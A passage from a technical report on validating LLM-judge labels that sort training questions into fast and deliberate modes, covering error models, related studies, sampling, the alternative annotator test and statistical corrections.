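A simple model gives an idea of how much of the benefit survives when some labels are wrong. Suppose that half of the questions need deliberation, and that judges mislabel a proportion *e* of each kind. Suppose also that each correct label adds the same small amount to the trained model's accuracy and each wrong label subtracts that amount. Random labels are right half the time, so their effects cancel out. For labels with error rate *e*,

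gain over random labels = (1 − *e*)*G* − *eG* = (1 − 2*e*)*G*

where *G* is the gain from perfect labels. At an error rate of 0.3, 40 percent of the gain survives. The loss is larger than 30 percent because a wrong label does harm as well as failing to help.

Li, Chen and colleagues' examination study gives a rough idea of a realistic error rate. DeepSeek-R1's difficulty ratings correspond to two-way labels that are right about 64 percent of the time. Labels that accurate would preserve 28 percent of the gain. But they would describe difficulty for students, and DeepSeek-R1 could be more or less accurate at labelling questions as fast or deliberate.

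The model also shows how much voting might add. Suppose that perfect labels would improve accuracy by 5 points, and that one judge is right 70 percent of the time:

| Labels | Error rate | Share of gain that survives | Gain over random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30.0% | 40% | 2.0 points |
| Five judges, shared misleading questions | 22.0% | 56% | 2.8 points |
| Five judges, independent errors | 16.3% | 67% | 3.4 points |

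The second row uses the earlier example in which a fifth of the questions mislead most judges. Voting then adds 0.8 points. An unpaired test with 80 percent power would need nearly 50,000 questions per model to detect an effect that small, so GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, is unlikely to show whether five judges are better than one.

The formula assumes, among other things, that the two kinds of question are equally common and equally easy to mislabel. If they are not, the share of the gain that survives is the accuracy on deliberate questions plus the accuracy on fast questions, minus 1. The gain here is measured against random labels that call the same number of questions fast. In the earlier example, where judges labelled 90 percent of deliberate questions correctly but only 40 percent of fast ones, one judge would preserve 30 percent of the gain. A vote of five would preserve only 31 percent,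 although it raises overall accuracy by 6 points.

Another assumption in the formula is that judges mislabel questions equally often whether reasoning helps a lot or a little. The formula exaggerates the damage if judges mostly mislabel questions for which reasoning makes little difference, and understates it if they mostly mislabel those it helps most.

The formula also treats each label's effect as independent of the others. This assumption may fail in LoRA-PAR because SFT changes which questions the model can learn from in RL. For example, a deliberate label does not help while the model fails every attempt at the question, but it becomes useful if SFT on other questions raises the success rate above zero. Finally, *G* is unknown, and if it is close to zero, even perfect labels are not worth the effort of producing them.

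### What happens when models learn modes from labels

Lou and colleagues used labels to teach a model when to reason, not to divide questions between SFT and RL. Their labels came from one judge that read each conversation, without role-play or voting. They tested the results on 15 benchmarks and on the 1,000 everyday prompts whose labels people had verified:

| Training | Benchmark questions with reasoning | Average benchmark score | Match with verified labels |
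|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, never reasons | 0% | 43.6 | – |
| SFT, adaptive | 61.3% | 57.1 | 79.5% |
| SFT, always reasons | 100% | 58.5 | – |
| RL, never reasons | 0% | 47.7 | – |
| RL, adaptive, version 1 | 43.1% | 59.7 | 65.7% |
| RL, adaptive, version 2 | 53.3% | 62.8 | 81.6% |
| RL, adaptive, version 3 | 65.4% | 64.3 | 80.9% |
| RL, adaptive, version 4 | 67.7% | 64.4 | 67.8% |
| RL, always reasons | 100% | 65.0 | – |

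After SFT, the adaptive model scored only 1.4 points lower than one that always reasoned. A model that reasoned on a random 61.3 percent of questions would score about 52.8, assuming it was as accurate as the always-reasoning model when it reasoned and as the never-reasoning model when it didn't. The adaptive model scored 4.3 points higher, so it seems to have learned something from the labels about when to reason.

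Much of the 4.3-point gain may come from recognizing broad types of question. The adaptive model reasoned on every AIME problem but on fewer than 1 percent of the questions in two benchmarks of short factual questions. The separate benchmark scores imply that a model that reasoned as often as it did on each benchmark, but on randomly chosen questions, would average about 55.3, which accounts for 2.6 of the 4.3 points. The other 1.7 may come from choosing well between individual questions, though the mixed training data may also have improved the model's reasoning. On the 2025 AIME problems, for example, both models always reasoned, yet the adaptive one scored 56.7 and the other 52.3.

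Models that matched the labels more closely did not always score better on benchmarks. Version 4 had the highest score of the adaptive models but matched only 67.8 percent of the verified labels, while version 2 matched 81.6 percent and scored 1.6 points lower. The labels were for everyday prompts and the benchmarks used harder questions, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. The four versions differ only in their penalties for omitting and overusing reasoning. Lou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning let the model learn policies that go beyond the fixed labels.

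RL can also erase what a model has learned from the labels. After a stage of RL on mathematics, where reasoning nearly always helps, the model reasoned on essentially every prompt, and its agreement with the verified labels fell to 50.6 percent. Lou and colleagues prevented this by excluding the token that chooses the mode from this stage of training, which kept agreement at 81.3 percent. A developer who tests labels only after SFT, as Huang and colleagues did, could therefore see a benefit that later disappears in RL.

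The main practical gain was that the model generated less text. Version 2 reasoned on only 3.18 percent of real requests from mobile users, and its average response was 69 percent shorter than that of the model that always reasoned. These figures don't show whether the shorter answers were as good.

### Savings from measured labels

*HRBench* has a comparison between judged and measured labels, though its judge is the target model itself. Qwen3.5-9B first rated the difficulty of each question and chose a mode accordingly. The researchers then trained it to choose the cheapest mode that had produced correct answers in repeated attempts. They averaged the results over five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming:

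| How Qwen3.5-9B chose a mode | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always thinking | 40.9% | 16,400 |
| Never thinking | 42.4% | 5,500 |
| Its own difficulty ratings | 44.1% | 14,300 |
| SFT on measured labels | 44.5% | 9,900 |
| RL | 44.6% | 5,000 |

Supervised fine-tuning on measured labels cut token use by 31 percent but raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. The paper concludes that training mainly teaches a model when to skip unnecessary reasoning. Better labels can't help when neither mode finds the answer, which was common on the graduate-level science questions. The untrained model selected the deliberate mode for 93 percent of these questions and still got nearly half of them wrong.

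The RL result is harder to interpret. On AIME 2025, the model averaged 7,100 tokens after RL, compared with 12,800 when it answered every question without thinking. Choosing between thinking and not thinking can't explain so large a saving. The model could also think within a limited budget, which may account for some of it.

The benefit of thinking also depended on the subject. Without thinking, Qwen3.5-9B was 7.4 points less accurate on mathematics but 11.8 points more accurate on programming. Thinking may have lowered accuracy on programming because some reasoning traces reached the limit of 32,768 tokens before the model had written its program. Judges would probably label competitive programming problems deliberate, and for this model most of those labels would lower accuracy.

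No single way of choosing between fast and deliberate mode was best for every model. Models with 9 billion or 1.1 trillion parameters did best when a prompt told them to adjust their own reasoning. Those with 20 billion or 671 billion did slightly better when they first answered directly, then started again with thinking if they seemed uncertain. A gain from labels on one target model may therefore not carry over to another.

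### Fast examples do not produce a purely fast mode

The proportion of reasoned to direct answers in the training data can change a model's behaviour even if nobody sorts the questions by whether they need reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each. One copy learned only from reasoned answers, one only from direct answers, and one from a mixture of about five reasoned answers to every four direct ones.

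In direct mode, the model trained on the mixture of direct and reasoned examples behaved much like a reasoning model. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its answers averaged 2,971 tokens and its accuracy was 77.4 percent, compared with 430 tokens and 53.1 percent for the model trained only on direct answers. Some of what it learned from the reasoned examples had carried over to its direct answers. If the same happens in LoRA-PAR, a change in accuracy need not mean that the labels sent the right questions to each stage.

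Wang and colleagues found that direct answers became shorter with more training data, a moderately larger share of direct examples, different questions for the two modes, or a first phase of training on reasoned answers alone. With 20,000 examples, the separate first phase shortened direct answers on MATH500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. These are properties of the training set or schedule, not of individual labels. If 40 percent of questions are labelled fast in one set and 60 percent in another, the different shares of direct examples may be enough to make the trained models differ.

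Shortening answers can also reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues combined a larger dataset with a separate first phase and nearly halved the length of direct answers on MATH500, from 1,086 tokens to 586, with no loss of accuracy. On MMLU's science and mathematics questions, the same change halved the length but reduced accuracy from 81.0 to 60.6 percent. Many of the longer direct answers had apparently been correct because the model was still reasoning in them.

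A model may not need judged labels to learn when to reason. In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) first train a model on random samples of its own correct answers, some direct and some reasoned. They then use RL to train only the token that chooses between the modes, with rewards based on how often each mode succeeds. Even before RL, the probability a small model assigned to the direct mode was a useful guide. With a strict cutoff on that probability, the model answered 62 of the 500 MATH500 problems directly and got 93.6 percent of them right. Its overall accuracy was 83.8 percent, compared with 83.6 percent when it always reasoned.

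This method still uses some information about which questions need reasoning. Kim and colleagues keep only correct answers, so the direct examples come from questions that the model can answer without a reasoning trace. In effect, the model labels questions by its measured performance while generating its own training data.

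## How to validate the labels before training

A developer can test judged labels before training on them, mostly by running the target model on a few hundred questions. The table lists the steps in order. Researchers developed the published methods for other kinds of label, so using them here is this report's recommendation.

| Step | Failure it detects | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Define the label for one target model and checkpoint | Judges and developer mean different things, or labels go out of date | Recommendation, supported by research on training |
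| Measure a random sample | Judges agree on wrong labels | Standard sampling theory |
| Compare error rates with simple rules, and repeat the labelling | Labels add little to question length, or change from run to run | Recommendation, supported by research on label stability |
| Compare judges with people where answers can't be checked | Judges are worse than the people they replace | Published test |
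| Correct the estimated share of deliberate questions | Judges overuse one label | Published method |
| Train on competing sets of labels | Accurate labels don't improve the model | Recommendation |

### Fix what the label means

The developer should first define a deliberate label, for example as a question on which reasoning helps LLaMA2 7B enough to justify the cost of the extra tokens. The definition should include the prompt for each mode, the token limit and the price of a token, because changing any of these can change the label. Otherwise, a judge that is only using a different definition may seem to make errors.

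The definition should also name a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one point in training. Several recent RL methods treat a question's difficulty as something that changes during training. *HTPO* (2026) describes difficulty as relative to the model's current abilities and estimates it from the share of failures in the latest group of attempts. *DARE* (2026) also updates its estimates during training. It rewards short correct answers on easy questions and gives hard questions extra attempts, some with a past successful solution as a hint.

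*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) warns that fixed difficulty labels may stop fitting a model as it improves. But in its test on mathematics problems that people had sorted by difficulty, the model remained more accurate on the easier levels, and the gap between levels grew before stabilising. A ranking of questions by difficulty may therefore stay valid longer than a cutoff between fast and deliberate, at least on average.

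A developer using LoRA-PAR could measure 100 deliberate questions again after SFT, before using them for RL. Some labels will change by chance, so the developer should also measure the starting checkpoint twice on the same questions. If 10 labels change between those two measurements and 30 change after SFT, training has probably made about 20 of the 100 labels out of date.

### Measure a random sample

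The developer next draws a random sample and finds a reference label for each question by running the target model with and without reasoning. To estimate an accuracy of *a* to within a margin *m*, with 95 percent confidence, the sample needs

*n* = 1.96² × *a*(1 − *a*) / *m*²

questions. For an accuracy near 80 percent and a margin of 4 percentage points, *n* is 384. Halving the margin takes four times as many. The size of the full set hardly matters, so 384 questions are enough to check 10,000 labels or a million. At the earlier estimate of 12,900 tokens per question, measuring them takes about 5 million tokens.

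A stratified sample ensures that rare kinds of question are included. The developer divides the questions by subject, length and vote split, then samples at random within each group. The developer should use only a few groups, because even 48 questions from one group give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Suppose that five judges have labelled 10,000 questions, and the developer measures 128 from each type of vote. These figures are invented:

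| Vote | Questions | Labels correct | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 6,000 | 80% | 1,200 |
| 4–1 | 2,500 | 64% | 900 |
| 3–2 | 1,500 | 53% | 700 |

Weighting the three accuracies by group size gives the correct estimate, 72 percent. Their simple average is only 66 percent because it gives the narrow votes too much weight.

Unanimous votes are the most reliable in this example, but they still account for 43 percent of the wrong labels, so the sample has to include them. Shared errors may also favour one label. On the sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51 percent of the mistakes came from overuse of "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5 percent of all pairs.

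Reference labels contain errors too, because they come from a limited number of runs. If judges are right 80 percent of the time and the reference labels are independently wrong 10 percent of the time, the two will match on only 74 percent of questions. The developer can estimate this noise by splitting the runs in half and checking how often the halves give the same label. It also helps to report accuracy separately for questions with a clearly positive or negative net benefit, where a wrong label matters most.

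Requests for poems or advice need human reference labels. People who read only the request would be guessing whether the target model needs to reason, much as the judges do. A better method would be to show them two responses in random order, one written with reasoning and one without, and ask whether either is clearly better.

Ke and colleagues describe a practical way to collect human labels. Ten professionals first labelled about 50 items from each dataset. The researchers answered the labellers' questions and rewrote the unclear rules, and five of the ten then labelled each item independently. Labelling seven datasets of 1,500 items each cost $4,078, or about 8 cents per label. At that price, five labels for each of 384 questions would cost about $150, though comparing two long responses would probably cost more.

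### Report errors for each label

A single accuracy figure can hide a serious weakness in one label. Sensitivity is the share of questions needing deliberation that the judges label deliberate. Specificity is the share of the other questions that they label fast. Suppose the sample gives a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, which imply the following counts for the same 10,000 questions:

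| | Labelled deliberate | Labelled fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be deliberate | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Should be fast | 2,400 | 5,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

Of the fast labels, 93 percent are correct, but only 40 percent of the deliberate labels are. LoRA-PAR uses fast questions for SFT and deliberate ones for RL, so the SFT questions would be mostly well chosen, but 60 percent of the RL questions would not need deliberation.

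The judges label 72 percent of the questions correctly. Labelling every question fast would be correct for 80 percent, but it would leave no questions for RL. Youden's index, *J*, accounts for this by giving a score of 0 to any rule that labels every question the same way. It equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.5 for the judges. In the simple model of label errors described earlier, *J* is also the share of the possible training gain that remains after label errors.

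The developer should apply the same measures to a rule based on length. Suppose that labelling the longest 4,000 questions deliberate catches 1,500 of the 2,000 that need it. This rule is right on 70 percent of questions and has a *J* of 0.44, so the judges are only slightly better than a word count. The developer can also compare the judges with a rule based on subject, but should choose each subject's label using half of the sample and test the labels on the other half.

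Sensitivity and specificity are less precise than overall accuracy because each is estimated from only part of the sample. A simple random sample of 384 would include only about 77 questions that need deliberation, so the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points for sensitivity and 5 for specificity.

The developer should also check how often the final labels change when the judges label the sample again. Camuffo and colleagues recommend repeating the labelling across several prompts, runs and models, and reporting the reliability of each separately. With three prompts, three runs and five judges, 384 questions need 17,280 labels. Camuffo and colleagues also warn against trying prompts until one produces the desired result. A developer who uses the reference labels to choose a prompt therefore needs a new sample to test it.

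Labels that are 95 percent accurate can still bias later results if the errors are related to what the researcher is studying, according to a proof by Ludwig and colleagues (2025) cited by Camuffo and colleagues. For example, if judges mostly mislabel long, easy questions, RL training will include too many of them, and a change in the trained model might be due to their length.

### The alternative annotator test

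When only people can supply reference labels, even a good judge will not match those labels perfectly, because people disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test requires at least three people to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

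The test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person's labels and the model's with everyone else's. Suppose Ana labels a request fast, while Ben, Chloe and the model label it deliberate. With Ana left out, the model matches both remaining people and Ana matches neither, so the model does better. With Ben left out, he and the model both match Chloe but not Ana, so they tie.

For each person *j*, the test calculates two proportions. The model's, *ρ*ⱼᶠ, is the share of items on which it matches the others at least as well as person *j* does. The person's, *ρ*ⱼʰ, is the share on which person *j* matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both. The model wins against person *j* if the data show with enough confidence that

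*ρ*ⱼᶠ > *ρ*ⱼʰ − *ε*

where *ε* is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test statistic is

*t* = (*d̄* − *ε*) / (*s* / √*n*)

where *d̄* is *ρ*ⱼʰ − *ρ*ⱼᶠ, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference across items, and *n* is the number of items. A sufficiently negative *t* counts as a win for the model.

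Suppose that on 100 items the model does better than Ana on 10, Ana does better on 15, and they tie on 75. Then *ρ*ᶠ is 0.85, *ρ*ʰ is 0.90 and *s* is 0.5. With an *ε* of 0.15, *t* is (0.05 − 0.15) / 0.05 = −2, and the one-sided *p*-value is 0.024. The model can therefore win even though Ana did better more often, because the test allows some loss of quality in return for lower cost.

Comparing the model with several people increases the risk of a false win, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction for multiple comparisons. With three people, a *p*-value of 0.024 counts as a win only if the other two *p*-values are below about 0.027. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

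Passing the test justifies using the model in place of another annotator like those in the test, for the same task and similar items. It does not show that the labels reflect how much deliberation helps, because people and model judges may make the same mistakes about which questions need it. Labels based on measured benefit are therefore better wherever a program can check the answers.

The choice of people and items also affects the result. A model passes more easily when it is compared with weak annotators, so Calderon and colleagues advise reporting how well the people agree. A model can also pass by repeating a very common label. In one of their datasets, people gave summaries the top score for consistency 89 percent of the time, and a model that always gave that score would have passed. They correct for this by giving more weight to items with rare labels, which a developer should do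 if most questions are deliberate.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt usually helped, but majority voting across models and prompts did no better. A developer with some reference labels might therefore gain more by including a few in one judge's prompt than by adding judges.

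The original test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws at least three human labels for each, and replaces one with the model's label. The model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than a small margin. The default margin is 10 percent, so if people have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, it may fall to 0.56. The paper recommends the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35 percent of 201 model-dataset combinations, and in 47 percent when each model used its best prompt.

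Trying more judges makes it more likely that at least one will pass. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, applied the original test to 5,787 combinations of models and prompts over 103 scoring criteria. Only 42 percent of the combinations passed, but 87 percent of the criteria had at least one passing combination. With an average of 56 combinations tried per criterion, some may have passed by luck. A developer who tries many judges should test the chosen one on new items.

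### Correct the estimated share

Judges' errors also distort the estimated number of deliberate questions. In the example above, judges label 40 percent of questions deliberate when only 20 percent should be. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If *π* is the true share of deliberate questions, the share labelled deliberate is

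labelled share = *π* × sensitivity + (1 − *π*) × (1 − specificity)

because it includes both correct labels and fast questions that the judges mislabelled. Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, the corrected share is (0.4 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.7 − 1), or 20 percent.

This corrects the overall share of deliberate labels but not the individual labels. If the developer changed 2,000 of the 4,000 deliberate labels to fast at random, the share would be right, but still only 40 percent of the remaining deliberate labels would be correct. The corrected share can help the developer plan how much RL to pay for or compare two datasets.

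The correction can be imprecise because it divides by *J*. A random sample also gives a direct estimate, which is simply the share of its questions with a deliberate reference label. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction with prediction-powered inference. This method takes the share labelled deliberate by the judges and subtracts the amount by which they overestimated it in the sample. A tuned version relies less on the judges when they are less informative. The formulas in the two papers give these 95 percent margins for the example, with 10,000 judged questions and a simple random sample of 384:

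| Method | Deliberate share | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judged labels without correction | 40% | ±1.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 20% | ±9.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | ±5.0 points |
| Measured sample alone | 20% | ±4.0 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 20% | ±3.7 points |

The uncorrected estimate has the smallest margin of error but is wrong by 20 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes this bias, but the result is less than half as precise as the measured sample alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if judges are equally accurate on both labels, the correction can be more precise than the sample only if that accuracy is at least 85 percent.

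The correction is more useful for a new set of questions with a different share of deliberate ones. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference does not. But small changes in those rates matter: if specificity is 0.65 on the new questions and the developer still uses 0.7, the estimate will be 28 percent when the true share is 20 percent. A negative estimate is a clear sign that the old rates don't apply.

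Error rates may not carry over to a new target model either. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used model judges to compare the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, although it was actually 5 points ahead. The risk is at least as great when labelling questions as fast or deliberate as when grading answers, because a new target model also changes which labels are correct. Fiedler advises reporting *J* with a confidence interval and making weaker claims when *J* is low.

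### Decide what to do with split votes

When votes on a question are split, a developer can test the question on the target model, ask people to label it or leave it out. None of the published tests compares these options for fast and deliberate labels.

Measuring is the best choice when a program can check the answers. In the example, measuring all 1,500 questions whose votes split 3–2 would correct about 700 labels and raise overall accuracy from 72 to 79 percent, if the measured labels are right. Measuring 1,500 unanimous questions instead would correct about 300. Either set would take about 19 million tokens, at 12,900 per question. If a question is still unclear after 16 runs in each mode, the developer can stop and accept either label.

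People are more useful when answers can't be checked, provided they compare the target model's responses. If they also disagree with each other, the developer should not treat a narrow majority as a firm label.

Leaving out the 3–2 questions would raise the accuracy of the remaining labels to only 75 percent, because most of the wrong labels have larger majorities. It would also change the training data, and if judges tend to disagree about questions that the target model sometimes solves, it would remove some of the best material for RL. A developer who leaves questions out should check their subjects and lengths, and remove the same questions from every set of labels in the training comparison.

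### Compare the labels in training

Labels can pass all these checks without improving the trained model, so the last step is to run the training comparison outlined earlier, using judged, measured, random and length-based labels.

The developer can save money by comparing measured labels with random ones first. If measured labels do no better, judged labels, which only approximate them, are unlikely to help. In that case, either the division between SFT and RL matters little for this model, or the benefit of deliberation is the wrong basis for dividing the questions. If measured labels do help, the developer can add the judged and length-based sets. Judged labels are worth paying for only if they do better than length-based ones.

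Each set needs several training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *δ* points, each set needs roughly

runs = 15.7 × *s*² / *δ*²

where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. If *s* is 1 point, twice the value estimated for LoRA-PAR's SFT runs, detecting a 1-point difference takes 16 runs per set. Using the same seeds for every set may reduce this number, because some of the random variation will then affect all the sets alike.

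The developer should decide before training how large an improvement would justify using judged labels. One possible rule is to use them only if they beat length-based labels by at least 1 point and the confidence interval excludes zero. If measuring labels is also feasible, judged labels could still be acceptable if the interval rules out a loss of more than, say, half a point against measured ones. The reasoning is the same as for the allowance *ε* in the alternative annotator test. Setting the limits in advance prevents the developer from choosing a limit that the results happen to meet. The final comparison should also use test questions that were not used to choose the judges or prompts.

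### Whether measurement makes judges unnecessary

If the developer has to run the target model to check the judges, and that model is small, there is a strong case for measuring every question instead of using judges. For *DynamicMind*, Li and colleagues measured every training question. Based on the average response lengths they report for Llama-3.1-8B, this took roughly 120 to 400 million tokens, depending on the mix of mathematics and everyday questions.

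For questions with checkable answers, such as GSM8K's, Huang and colleagues could probably have measured every label for less than a panel of five reasoning judges would cost. Five judges that each write 500 tokens per question produce 25 million tokens for 10,000 questions. Running LLaMA2 7B 16 times in each mode on the same questions also takes about 25 million tokens if its worked solutions average 150 tokens, and its tokens are much cheaper than those of a large judge.

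Judges become more useful as the set of questions grows, because the sample needed to check them stays the same size. Measuring a million questions at 12,900 tokens each would take 12.9 billion tokens, while checking the judges on a sample of 384 takes about 5 million. The developer can use the judged labels if their error rates are acceptable, or train a predictor on a larger measured sample if they are not.

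The developer can use the sample to check the judges only on questions like those in it. Before using the judges on requests for advice, the developer still needs people to compare the target model's responses to such requests, which also requires running the model.
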